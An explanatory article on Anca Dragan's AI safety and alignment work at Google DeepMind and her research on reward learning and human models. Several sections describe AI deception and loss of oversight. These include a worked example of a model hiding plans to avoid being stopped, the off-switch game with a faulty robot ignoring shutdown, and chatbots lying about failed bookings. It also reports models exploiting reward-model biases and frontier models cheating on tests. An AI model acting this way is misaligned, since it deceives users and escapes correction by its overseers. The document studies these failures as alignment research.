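# Anca Dragan's interviews on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind

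## What is Anca Dragan's job at Google DeepMind, and how is the safety work organised?

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who took leave around the start of 2024 to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini language models. Her doctorate, at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, was on "legible" motion planning, which means making a robot move so that a person watching can tell what it is about to do. At Berkeley she runs the InterACT Lab, which works on algorithms for AI agents that share a task or a space with people. She also consulted for six years for Waymo, Google's sister company in self-driving cars, according to *Anca Dragan*, her first-person biography on the conference-recording site Underline. An older biography, also titled *Anca Dragan*, lists her as a staff research scientist at Waymo,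 advising the team responsible for prediction and planning.

Dragan has explained her job at Google in a handful of talks and interviews since taking it. The main one is Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), a podcast episode in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed her about alignment and existential threats. In 2024, at least, Dragan ran both the teams that work on the safety of the current Gemini models and the teams that prepare for much stronger ones.

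### Some basic terms

In the Underline biography, Dragan defines alignment as "getting AI agents to do what people actually want". This is harder than it sounds because an AI system can only pursue a target it has been given or has learned, and that target may not accurately represent what people want.

In much of AI, the target is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and developers build or train the agent to get the highest score it can. The rule is easy to write for chess, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody can write down the whole rule for a household robot or a chatbot. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said roboticists used to assume that the reward function "falls from the sky", which leaves only the job of optimising it. In the version Dragan prefers, the reward function is in a person's head. The agent never observes it directly and has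 to work it out from what the person says and does.

A reward model is a reward function learned from human feedback instead of written by hand. To make one for a chatbot, developers ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, then use many such comparisons to fit a model that gives the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Dragan and her colleagues were learning reward functions from comparisons between two options in 2015 and 2016, before the technique had that name.

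RLHF is one part of post-training, which comes after a language model has learned to predict text and shapes how it behaves towards users. Whoever runs post-training therefore has a good deal of influence over how safe the finished model is.

### The job as Dragan announced it

Dragan announced her job at Google DeepMind in December 2023, at the start of a short workshop talk that the nonprofit FAR.AI has put online. She had been a professor for eight years and had come to alignment through robotics. She told the audience that, with AI capabilities rising, it was time to contribute in industry as well.

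She said the work would cover near-term and long-term risks, from both the generative AI of the day and later generations. She expected to collaborate closely with Google's responsibility teams, which look at the social effects and misuse of its models. Google DeepMind was also putting more money and people into safety, partly to expand its group in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Dragan would be based. (The lab's headquarters are in London.) Only the opening of the talk is evidence about the lab's plans. Dragan introduced the rest, a technical argument about errors in how AI systems interpret human feedback, as "putting my Berkeley hat on".

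TechCrunch interviewed Dragan by email in February 2024. The reporter thought her consulting for Waymo might draw disapproval, given the company's recent driving record, and he questioned whether someone responsible for such serious risks should split her time between Google DeepMind and Berkeley. Dragan replied that the research at the two places was related and complementary.

The worry about her time has some basis, though less than the article suggested. In the 2023 talk, Dragan said she was taking leave from Berkeley, and her Underline biography also describes her as "currently on leave". But she writes there, in the present tense, that she runs the InterACT Lab and is still a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre on alignment. She evidently kept her research group while on leave from her professorship. The number of hours she spent on each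 job per week is not public.

The same biography describes her aims most fully, and they are close to those she listed for TechCrunch. She wants Gemini models to understand human preferences better and more robustly, to withstand adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make them misbehave), and to take account of the fact that people hold different values. She also wants people to be able to oversee the models in an informed way. These aims are meant to address both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Dragan's job description covered both, although some labs and researchers treat them as rival causes with competing budgets.

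### The teams in August 2024

The clearest public account of the organisation is a post that Google DeepMind's safety researchers published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, in August 2024. Dragan led an organisation named AI Safety and Alignment, with these parts:

- **AGI Safety and Alignment**, which works on existential risk from AI, meaning risks on the scale of human extinction. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The team had two halves. AGI Alignment covered research such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well alone. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and looked after the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published procedure for detecting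 and responding to severe risks from its strongest models.
- **Gemini Safety**, which did safety training for the Gemini models of the day.
- **Voices of All in Alignment**, which worked on alignment techniques for people who disagree about values.

Dragan was also on the leadership team of AGI Safety and Alignment, with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was the executive sponsor. The structure matches Dragan's stated aims fairly closely, with a separate team for pluralism.

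The researchers wrote with some pride that Frontier Safety, a small team, had led the company-wide strategy. Google puts language models into many products, while a smaller company might have one chatbot and one interface for programmers, so a safety framework at Google has to work for many groups with different plans.

The AGI Safety and Alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to the date of the post, a combined increase of about 90% in around twenty months. The post didn't include a headcount. When a reader asked for one in the comments, a team member replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of the team, and that the growth rates were based on one arbitrary way of counting. If both sets of figures are roughly right, the team had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023.

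The estimate leaves out the people under Dragan who worked on present-day safety and adversarial robustness, so it must exclude much of Gemini Safety. Her whole organisation had more than 50 people, perhaps many more, but Google has not published the figure.

### What has changed since

The AGI Safety and Alignment team still exists under that name. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as the lab's main group working directly on existential risk. In 2024 the team did much of the Frontier Safety work, but by 2026 that work was spread across a very large number of teams at Google. Headcount is therefore even harder to establish, since many of the people who now assess severe risks belong to other departments.

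Long-term research is also less separate from work on the current product than it was. The team used to stay away from Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Its Deep Alignment area now works with Gemini teams to get its methods into the models people use. Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change, including that today's models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research. Dragan's 2023 job description already covered both present and future systems.

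In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave in early September for the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy.

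The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. According to the summary in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared that they would lose access to Gemini's developers and, as a result, be unable to ask the right research questions. A few asked unsuccessfully to join research teams that were staying in the lab. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on product safety.

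This was not the organisation that Dragan led in 2024, despite the headline in DIGITIMES, and neither account mentions her. The move does affect the job as she first described it. The plan in 2023 included working closely with responsibility colleagues, and 90 of those colleagues now have a different chain of command from the people who build Gemini. In the same month, Demis Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its leader, according to Google's memo of 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

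Dragan's own position is less clear than it was. FAR.AI's undated speaker page, *Anca Dragan*, still lists her as "Director, AI Safety and Alignment". Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, a listing for her July 2025 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a different role, in which she "co-leads post-training for Gemini". The listing is machine-written and comes from a third party, so it is weak evidence of her job title.

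Even so, Dragan may well co-lead post-training. In the abstract for that keynote, *What to optimize for*, she placed herself "at the heart of frontier AI development" and described working to make Gemini useful as well as safe, which would fit a role in post-training. Co-leading it would also be a real change in her job. An undated Google DeepMind job advertisement for Gemini Safety describes the Gemini post-training organisation as a separate group that Gemini Safety works with, and a co-lead of post-training is responsible for how capable and pleasant the model is, as well as how safe.

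The other evidence is weaker. Dragan co-wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a Google DeepMind post from September 2025, so she still had a public part in the lab's safety policy two months after the keynote. The post does not give job titles. Shah and Sebastian Farquhar signed the July 2026 update, which does not mention her. But that update covers one team, and Shah was already among its leaders in 2024, so her absence does not show that she had left the safety work. No public source confirms her title as of late 2026. She may hold the post-training role alongside the directorship, or instead of it.

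### The interviews and talks

| Date | Occasion | Host | Length | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | Workshop talk announcing the job | FAR.AI | A few minutes | Yes |
| February 2024 | Interview by email | TechCrunch | Written article | Not needed |
| 28 August 2024 | Podcast episode | Hannah Fry, for Google DeepMind | 38 minutes | Yes, in the Metacast app |
| 17 July 2025 | ICML keynote | ICML | One-hour slot | None on the event page, which has an abstract |
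| Undated | Talk, *My Journey in AI Safety and Alignment* | Listed by Underline | Not listed | None listed |

FAR.AI's page for the 2023 talk has the misleading heading "Optimized misalignment", which is Dragan's name for harm from an agent that competently pursues a goal people did not intend. Another workshop talk covers that subject, and the transcript on this page is the December 2023 announcement.

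Dragan's employer paid for and published the Fry episode, the longest conversation on the list, and its credits include the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". The episode is a good source for her reasoning about alignment, and the funding is no reason to doubt that she believes what she says. But it is poor evidence of how well the lab carries out its safety plans, because the host was working for the organisation under discussion. TechCrunch was the only one of these hosts that was both independent of Google and openly sceptical, and it asked more about her other commitments than about the lab's research. The workshop audience was expert, but the talk was brief and mostly about her Berkeley work.

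The keynote is the main item from 2025, and no long interview with Dragan from 2026 appears to be public. The fullest recent conversation with one of the lab's safety leaders is with Shah. The podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025 and introduced him as head of AGI safety and alignment.

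## How did work on robots shape Dragan's view of alignment?

A robot that helps somebody has to work out what that person is trying to do, and Dragan was already working on this problem as a doctoral student. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, described a demonstration in which a Microsoft Kinect, a motion-sensing camera, tracked her movements while a robot copied them. From the movements, the robot had to infer which object she wanted it to pick up. (FAR.AI has swapped the titles of this October 2024 talk and the 2023 one.)

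Dragan told the 2023 workshop that she had not worried about objectives early in her career because "robots just didn't work". Everyone wanted the robot arm to pick up the object without hitting anything, and it couldn't. In the abstract of her 2025 keynote, she dates the concern earlier, to an intuition in graduate school that what to optimise was a deeper question than how to optimise it. Either way, the question became the centre of her research only after she had moved to Berkeley.

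Dragan credits the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, over the champion Lee Sedol with shaping her view of alignment. (She places it in 2015, but the match was in March 2016.) She watched it with colleagues in the Berkeley AI lab and called it "a little bit of a holy crap moment". AlphaGo's objective was never a problem, because the rules of Go define winning, but she worried about how people would apply increasingly powerful optimisation to goals that no rulebook defines. Robots still had limited abilities. Dragan recalled a magazine cover on which a robot seemed to pour her coffee, when in fact one person was pouring liquid nitrogen and another was blowing air.

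Dragan's work on self-driving cars at Waymo, where she spent one day a week, gave her concrete examples of how hard it is to specify an objective. She had to ask how to define a passenger's comfort, or driving that doesn't frighten people. Crossing a double line is technically illegal in California, but a car should sometimes do it, so its objective has to specify when.

Her other example from those years is a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a carefully built house of cards. The instruction doesn't specify that the cards aren't part of the mess. Rohin Shah, then a student in her lab, worked on getting a robot to infer from the existence of such a thing that somebody cares about it. Dragan gave a more everyday example in *Human-Robot Interaction and Reward Engineering*, a 2020 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast. Lining up shoes neatly takes effort, so if a robot finds them that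 way, the owner probably wants them that way. She cautioned that her own house is sometimes messy because she was busy, and a robot shouldn't conclude that she likes mess.

By 2020 Dragan had spent ten years tuning reward functions by hand. She told Fridman that an engineer thinks of some representative situations, adjusts the reward until the best behaviour in those situations looks right, and then has to hope the reward works everywhere else. Programmers no longer had to write rules for how a robot should move, but much of the hand-tuning had shifted to the reward.

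### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan's doctoral research also dealt with the reverse problem, in which a person watches a robot and tries to work out what it is doing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

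The motion people expect from a robot when they know its goal can differ from the motion that best reveals the goal to people who don't. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. An observer who knows this expects the efficient, nearly straight path, but for the first half of that path the robot could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out to the right, an observer who doesn't know the goal can tell sooner, but the path is odd to one who does. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* compares this swing to the exaggeration that Disney animators use, and notes that it comes out of the mathematics without anyone putting it in.

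The mathematics is mostly Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The observer starts with some idea of which goals are likely and assumes that the robot moves fairly efficiently towards its goal. As the robot moves, the observer updates the probability of each goal. To be legible, the robot picks the movement that makes its true goal seem as likely as possible to the observer.

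A robot can run the same calculation with the roles swapped to learn what a person wants. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's goals produce their behaviour, and that assumption causes most of the problems in the rest of Dragan's work on reward learning.

### Treating what people say and do as evidence

If the reward is in a person's head rather than given in advance, everything the person does is evidence about it, including their attempt to write it down. Dragan told Fridman that a written reward is not "gospel", because the designer is doing their best but is not an oracle. When someone pushes a robot arm away, a traditional controller may treat the push as a disturbance to resist. Dragan's group treated it as evidence that the robot was wrong about the best way to move. She and her collaborators developed the general idea in three papers, all with Dylan Hadfield-Menell,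 then a student at Berkeley, as first author.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models alignment as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching someone act, assuming the person is simply doing the task well. In the cooperative game, the person also has a reason to teach the robot.

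In the paper's example, a human makes two items in the first round, each a paperclip or a staple. In the second, a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot starts out thinking every split equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, the best choice for the first round alone, the robot infers a strong liking for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less in the first round, the robot can infer that the preferences are nearly equal and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's demonstration works much like the robot's exaggerated reach, and the paper compares its method to Dragan's earlier research on motion.

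Sometimes one action is the best choice under two different goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that, in this case, a robot that ignores the possibility of teaching cannot become certain of the true goal by seeing a person take that action, however rational it assumes the person to be.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is about designers' mistakes. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it.

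The proposed robot infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write the reward she wrote, given the places she had in mind. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour where there is no lava, so the robot should consider both equally likely and recognise its uncertainty when it encounters lava. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, though, because a planner that maximises the average reward behaves as if that average were the true reward. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it still considered plausible.

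In simulation, this kept the robot off the lava in simple maps, and it helped even when the robot had no direct indicator for lava. It worked less well when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into known types, because the robot then had to find a reward that fitted the sorted terrain and also work out how unsure to be about it. The method also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in the paper's example. It assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, and the researchers left systematic errors to future work.

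*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same reasoning to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. An invented example shows why waiting can be better. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its action is worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.8, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

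The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, it disappears once the person is wrong more than a third of the time. A robot that is certain its action is good should bypass anyone who might be wrong. This can be sensible, as in the paper's example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

Later work has kept the basic result but narrowed it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty defers too often to be useful. So the game gives designers a reason to build in uncertainty but doesn't establish how much is right.

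### The usual model of people

All of these methods need a human model, which relates what a person wants to what the person does. In the Fridman interview, Dragan gave a short history of the standard one. Economists in the 1940s treated people as maximising utility. In the late 1950s Luce and Shepard allowed for noise, so that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Roboticists took this over under the name Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between two answers, A and B, it says:

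P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the reward the person gives each answer. If the two answers are equally good, the person picks each half the time, and the bigger the gap, the more often the person picks the better one. Reward models for chatbots commonly use this formula to turn comparisons into scores. In the 2023 talk, Dragan called the assumption behind it "completely wrong", though sometimes useful.

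The formula treats all human error as noise, which averages out, but bias does not. In an invented example, A is truly better than B by 1, and an unbiased rater picks A 73% of the time. If B is more convincing, and this adds 1.5 to the rater's judgement of B, then B seems better by 0.5 and the rater picks A only 38% of the time. A learner that uses the standard formula will estimate that B is better by 0.5.

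More data makes this worse. With ten comparisons, A would still win a majority by luck about 13% of the time, but with a hundred, the chance is below 1%. The learner becomes more confident in the wrong ranking, and no one could detect the mistake from the ratings, because a rater who truly preferred B by 0.5 would produce the same data.

Dragan had seen the noisy model fail on robots well before chatbots. In *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad, people mostly crash, and their steering looks too erratic to fit the model. Her group tried assuming that players act sensibly but misunderstand the physics. They worked out which mistaken physics best explained the players' commands, then used the real physics to send the craft where the players had meant it to go. People could then land it. Dragan presented this to Fridman as evidence that researchers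 sometimes underestimate people when they dismiss them as irrational. She also said that on some days she wanted to "pack my bags and go home" because making sense of human behaviour felt so daunting.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared robots that knew what kind of irrational person they were watching with robots that always assumed the noisy-rational model. The wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes the person has foresight infers that the nearby reward must be about as good as the distant one.

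### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so the effects of small errors in the model matter a great deal. Those effects were the technical subject of Dragan's December 2023 talk. The paper behind the talk contains one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one.

The discouraging theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that an almost perfect model of a human can still lead to a terrible inferred reward. For any margin of error, however small, and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest error possible.

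The construction is contrived. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, as though a pilot favoured one exact thruster setting but not those just above or below it. The researchers acknowledge that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

The encouraging theorem rules out such cases by assuming log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never switch them to vanilla. Under a strong form of this assumption:

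average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones. The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper limit on the error in the reward. Partly correcting the human model also helps in the example of answers A and B, where a learner that allowed for half of the rater's bias would infer that A is better by 0.25. This understates the gap but gets the ranking right.

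Dragan said that the assumption "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost", and the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it. The experiments are more reassuring. When Hong and colleagues simulated people who overrate their control over events or care too much about immediate rewards, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They then collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers changed the learner's human model from a near-perfect pilot to one closer to these players, the learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.

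This is decent evidence for a narrow claim. The unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to capture a huge range of things people care about. The paper also studies demonstrations, while RLHF mostly learns from comparisons. Dragan concluded in the talk that better models of people will probably lead to better reward models, and that without better models of people, the learned rewards might be catastrophically bad. She admitted she had made only "a little bit of progress" on modelling people and hoped that large AI models, which have learned a lot about human behaviour, could help.

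### Where uncertainty helps and where it doesn't

Dragan's other remedy is for the learner to maintain a range of possible reward functions. RLHF normally settles on a single best estimate. Asked in October 2024 how to stop models from taking a value too far, Dragan said that a key lesson from Berkeley was to maintain uncertainty over the reward function. For example, if people have approved of a little persuasion, the learner should treat it as unknown whether they would approve of a lot.

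She immediately added that this "doesn't handle suboptimality". It doesn't help with systematically biased feedback, but it does help with spurious correlations, where a feature happened to accompany good answers in training and the learner can't tell whether people liked that feature or something else about the answers. The abstract for Dragan's *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences* makes a similar distinction, attributing reward model failures partly to confounding variables that are easier to learn and partly to misread human feedback.

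The remedy works for the lava but not for the biased rater. Alice's reward contains no information about lava, so a well-calibrated learner stays uncertain about it and can be cautious or ask. The rater's comparisons contain plenty of information, but all of it is misleading. A learner that began with a wide range of possible rewards would narrow it down to the false one and have little uncertainty left by the time caution mattered.

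Ryan Carey had raised a related objection to the off-switch result years earlier in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where he argued that a robot's incentive to accept shutdown depends on its designers having got everything else right. In his main example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's values that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky option as worth 2 or 54.

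The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's values, as it should be under the theory. But it rates the risky option higher whichever values the human has, so no instruction can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of runs. Each disaster loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per run, more than the working robots can make up.

In Carey's examples, the robot misrepresents what people value, but its model of how they choose is fine. The objection also applies fairly easily when the robot's model of how people choose is wrong. Suppose biased ratings have left a robot nearly certain that its plan is good, and the robot also knows that people sometimes make mistakes. When someone reaches for the switch, by the reasoning of the off-switch game, the robot should treat that as one of those mistakes. The theorem supporting deference doesn't apply,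 because it requires the robot's beliefs about the reward to be correct.

So Carey's objection holds against the idea that uncertainty over rewards is enough to keep a robot under control. It is a weaker objection to what Dragan said in 2024, since she had already conceded that the method fails when feedback is biased. Carey suggested relying on something simpler, such as a small, verified piece of code that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the robot has calculated. In the example, this turns the average loss into a gain of 0.9, but the gain disappears if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the states where the button works.

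## Why does Dragan think a model could know what people want and still work against it?

When Dragan began working on alignment in 2015, she worried that a robot would do damage because it lacked common sense. It might clear away a house of cards without knowing that anyone cared about it. By October 2024 she had dropped that worry. In her workshop talk on optimized misalignment, she pointed out that Gemini can tell that the person probably cares about the house of cards. She now expects that a model clever enough to be dangerous will also be able to predict what people would object to. She worries instead that training doesn't give the model the goal of doing what it knows people want.

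Dragan uses "know" in the fairly modest sense that a language model contains a lot of information about what people care about, having learned to predict human writing. But RLHF trains it to satisfy a separate reward model, and nobody has a reliable way to get the language model's knowledge into that reward model.

Dragan also seems to have changed her mind about how soon general AI might arrive. An undated profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists only her Berkeley post, so it probably predates her Google job. In it she is "highly skeptical" that current progress will lead to general AI anytime soon. But in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". That sentence is hedged and comes from a company post with four authors, so it isn't quite a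 personal forecast. Her concern never depended on general AI being close, since the older profile already included a warning that capable but narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects.

### The argument in steps

The talk collected the explanations that Dragan had found most convincing to Google executives and people at other labs. Many researchers didn't accept that there was anything to explain. She quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, as wanting policy based on "science, not science fiction". Her answer was to lay out a technical path to harm, so that a sceptic could say which step was wrong:

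1. Training gives a model a goal that differs slightly from what people want.
2. The model becomes able to pursue that goal coherently in situations unlike its training.
3. People would stop the model if they saw what it was doing, so hiding its actions serves the goal.

Dragan thought models in 2024 already had slightly wrong goals. The harm was small because the models couldn't do much and weren't good at pursuing goals in new situations.

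She borrowed an example about coding from Rohin Shah. Suppose a model gets good feedback when reviewers accept its code and deploy it. The code is efficient and passes its tests, but some of it has subtle faults that reviewers miss. The reward model learns to favour code that gets deployed, which isn't the same as code that does what people want. At first the difference hardly matters. Then the developers come to trust the model, give it wider permissions to run AI experiments and stop checking every change. The best way to get code deployed is now different, and anyone who wants to check the code, or wants less of it, is an obstacle. (Dragan joked that some software engineers have the same objective, because deploying code gets them promoted.)

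A model may achieve more of its goal by hiding a plan than by acting openly. As a made-up example, suppose a plan is worth 10 by the model's goal if it succeeds and 0 if people stop it. If the model acts openly, people stop the plan nine times out of ten, so it is worth 1 on average. If hiding the plan lowers the chance of being stopped to three in ten, it is worth 7 on average.

Dragan accepts the premise of a common objection, that a model smart enough to outwit its reviewers would also see that nobody wants the result. But she argues that a misaligned model is more dangerous if it understands people. A model that wrongly believed people would approve would gain nothing by hiding, so people would have plenty of chances to correct it. Her reasoning assumes that developers have trained models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions.

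### Where a wrong goal comes from

Often the person giving feedback can't see everything the model did. In Dragan's example, someone asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Alternatively, the model gets a thumbs up by persuading the user to want a different restaurant. The 2025 post by Dragan and colleagues has a version with cinema seats. Feedback can also be wrong when people do see what the model did. Someone with an addiction may dislike being told not to give in to it, even if they would like to be free of it.

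Another source is anything that never came up in training, like the lava in Dragan's work with Hadfield-Menell. Her example for language models is a reward for making users happy. This works until future science makes it possible to give people a false impression that all is well, which raters never had the chance to reject. Dragan apologised that this was "a little bit sci-fi sounding" and asked the audience for a better example. Ng would have a fair point here, but unforeseen problems are hard to train against partly because they are hard to name in advance.

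Some things, such as persuasion, are also good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose x units of persuasion are worth 2x − x², and raters only see answers with up to half a unit. Half a unit is worth 0.75, so a reward model that fits a straight line will assign persuasion a value of about 1.5 per unit. At four units it predicts a value of 6, when the true value is −8. Dragan has the same worry about power-seeking, since many tasks require a little of it.

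Dragan said that all of these failures depend on differences between training and use, such as longer tasks, new actions or new information. That is true of the lava and persuasion examples, but the restaurant booking example doesn't require such a difference, because the user rewards the hack during training.

### Experiments on feedback

Dragan's main evidence that RLHF can go wrong in this way was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

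After RLHF, the evaluators approved of the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. Dragan told the workshop that performance had got worse, which overstates the result a little. The evaluators did get much worse at judging the output. With a general reward model, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

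This study is much weaker evidence than it looked in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that the training setup had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive any of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

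When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The change of model also mattered, because when given the shortened stories, the newer model stayed near chance but didn't get worse.

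The original researchers told them the reward model's information was limited on purpose, since real raters can't check everything either. The paper didn't mention this, and it shouldn't have presented the setup as ordinary RLHF. But Dragan's point was about raters who can't see everything, and a judge who hasn't read the story is an extreme case of that. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger depends heavily on how much the judge can check.

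Dragan co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which studies feedback from users, a riskier kind than feedback from paid raters. The researchers repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

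In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users vulnerable, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging their urges. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to demonstrating Dragan's thesis, because the chatbot could still give good advice but training had taught it not to give that advice to vulnerable users.

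The harmful behaviour was also hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Mixing in safety data, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce it but improved the test scores.

The users were language models, which the researchers set up to give exploitable feedback. The study therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model but not how many real people would give it, though a very small minority would be enough to produce the same effect.

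### "Can't you just ask the model?"

If the model knows what people want, developers could ask it and use the answers as the target. Dragan called this "really promising", but she found the answers depended on the wording. She asked a model whether it would make people falsely think they were happy if really improving their lives was too costly. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, it said no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked only for a yes or no, it said yes.

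That is one example from 2024, and later models may well be more consistent. The user-feedback study contains a better test. Williams and colleagues used a second model to flag harmful conversations, which they removed from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the second model was worse at detecting. Training can still produce harmful behaviour that the second model misses, even when the conversations it flags are removed.

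A model's account of its own behaviour is also unreliable. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Developers deliberately trained it to do this so that auditors could practise on it, so it shows that a model can do both, but not that models develop this behaviour on their own.

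### Cheating in 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments are now very old. The more recent evidence is about cheating, where an agent completes a task in a way that its instructions or common sense rule out.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

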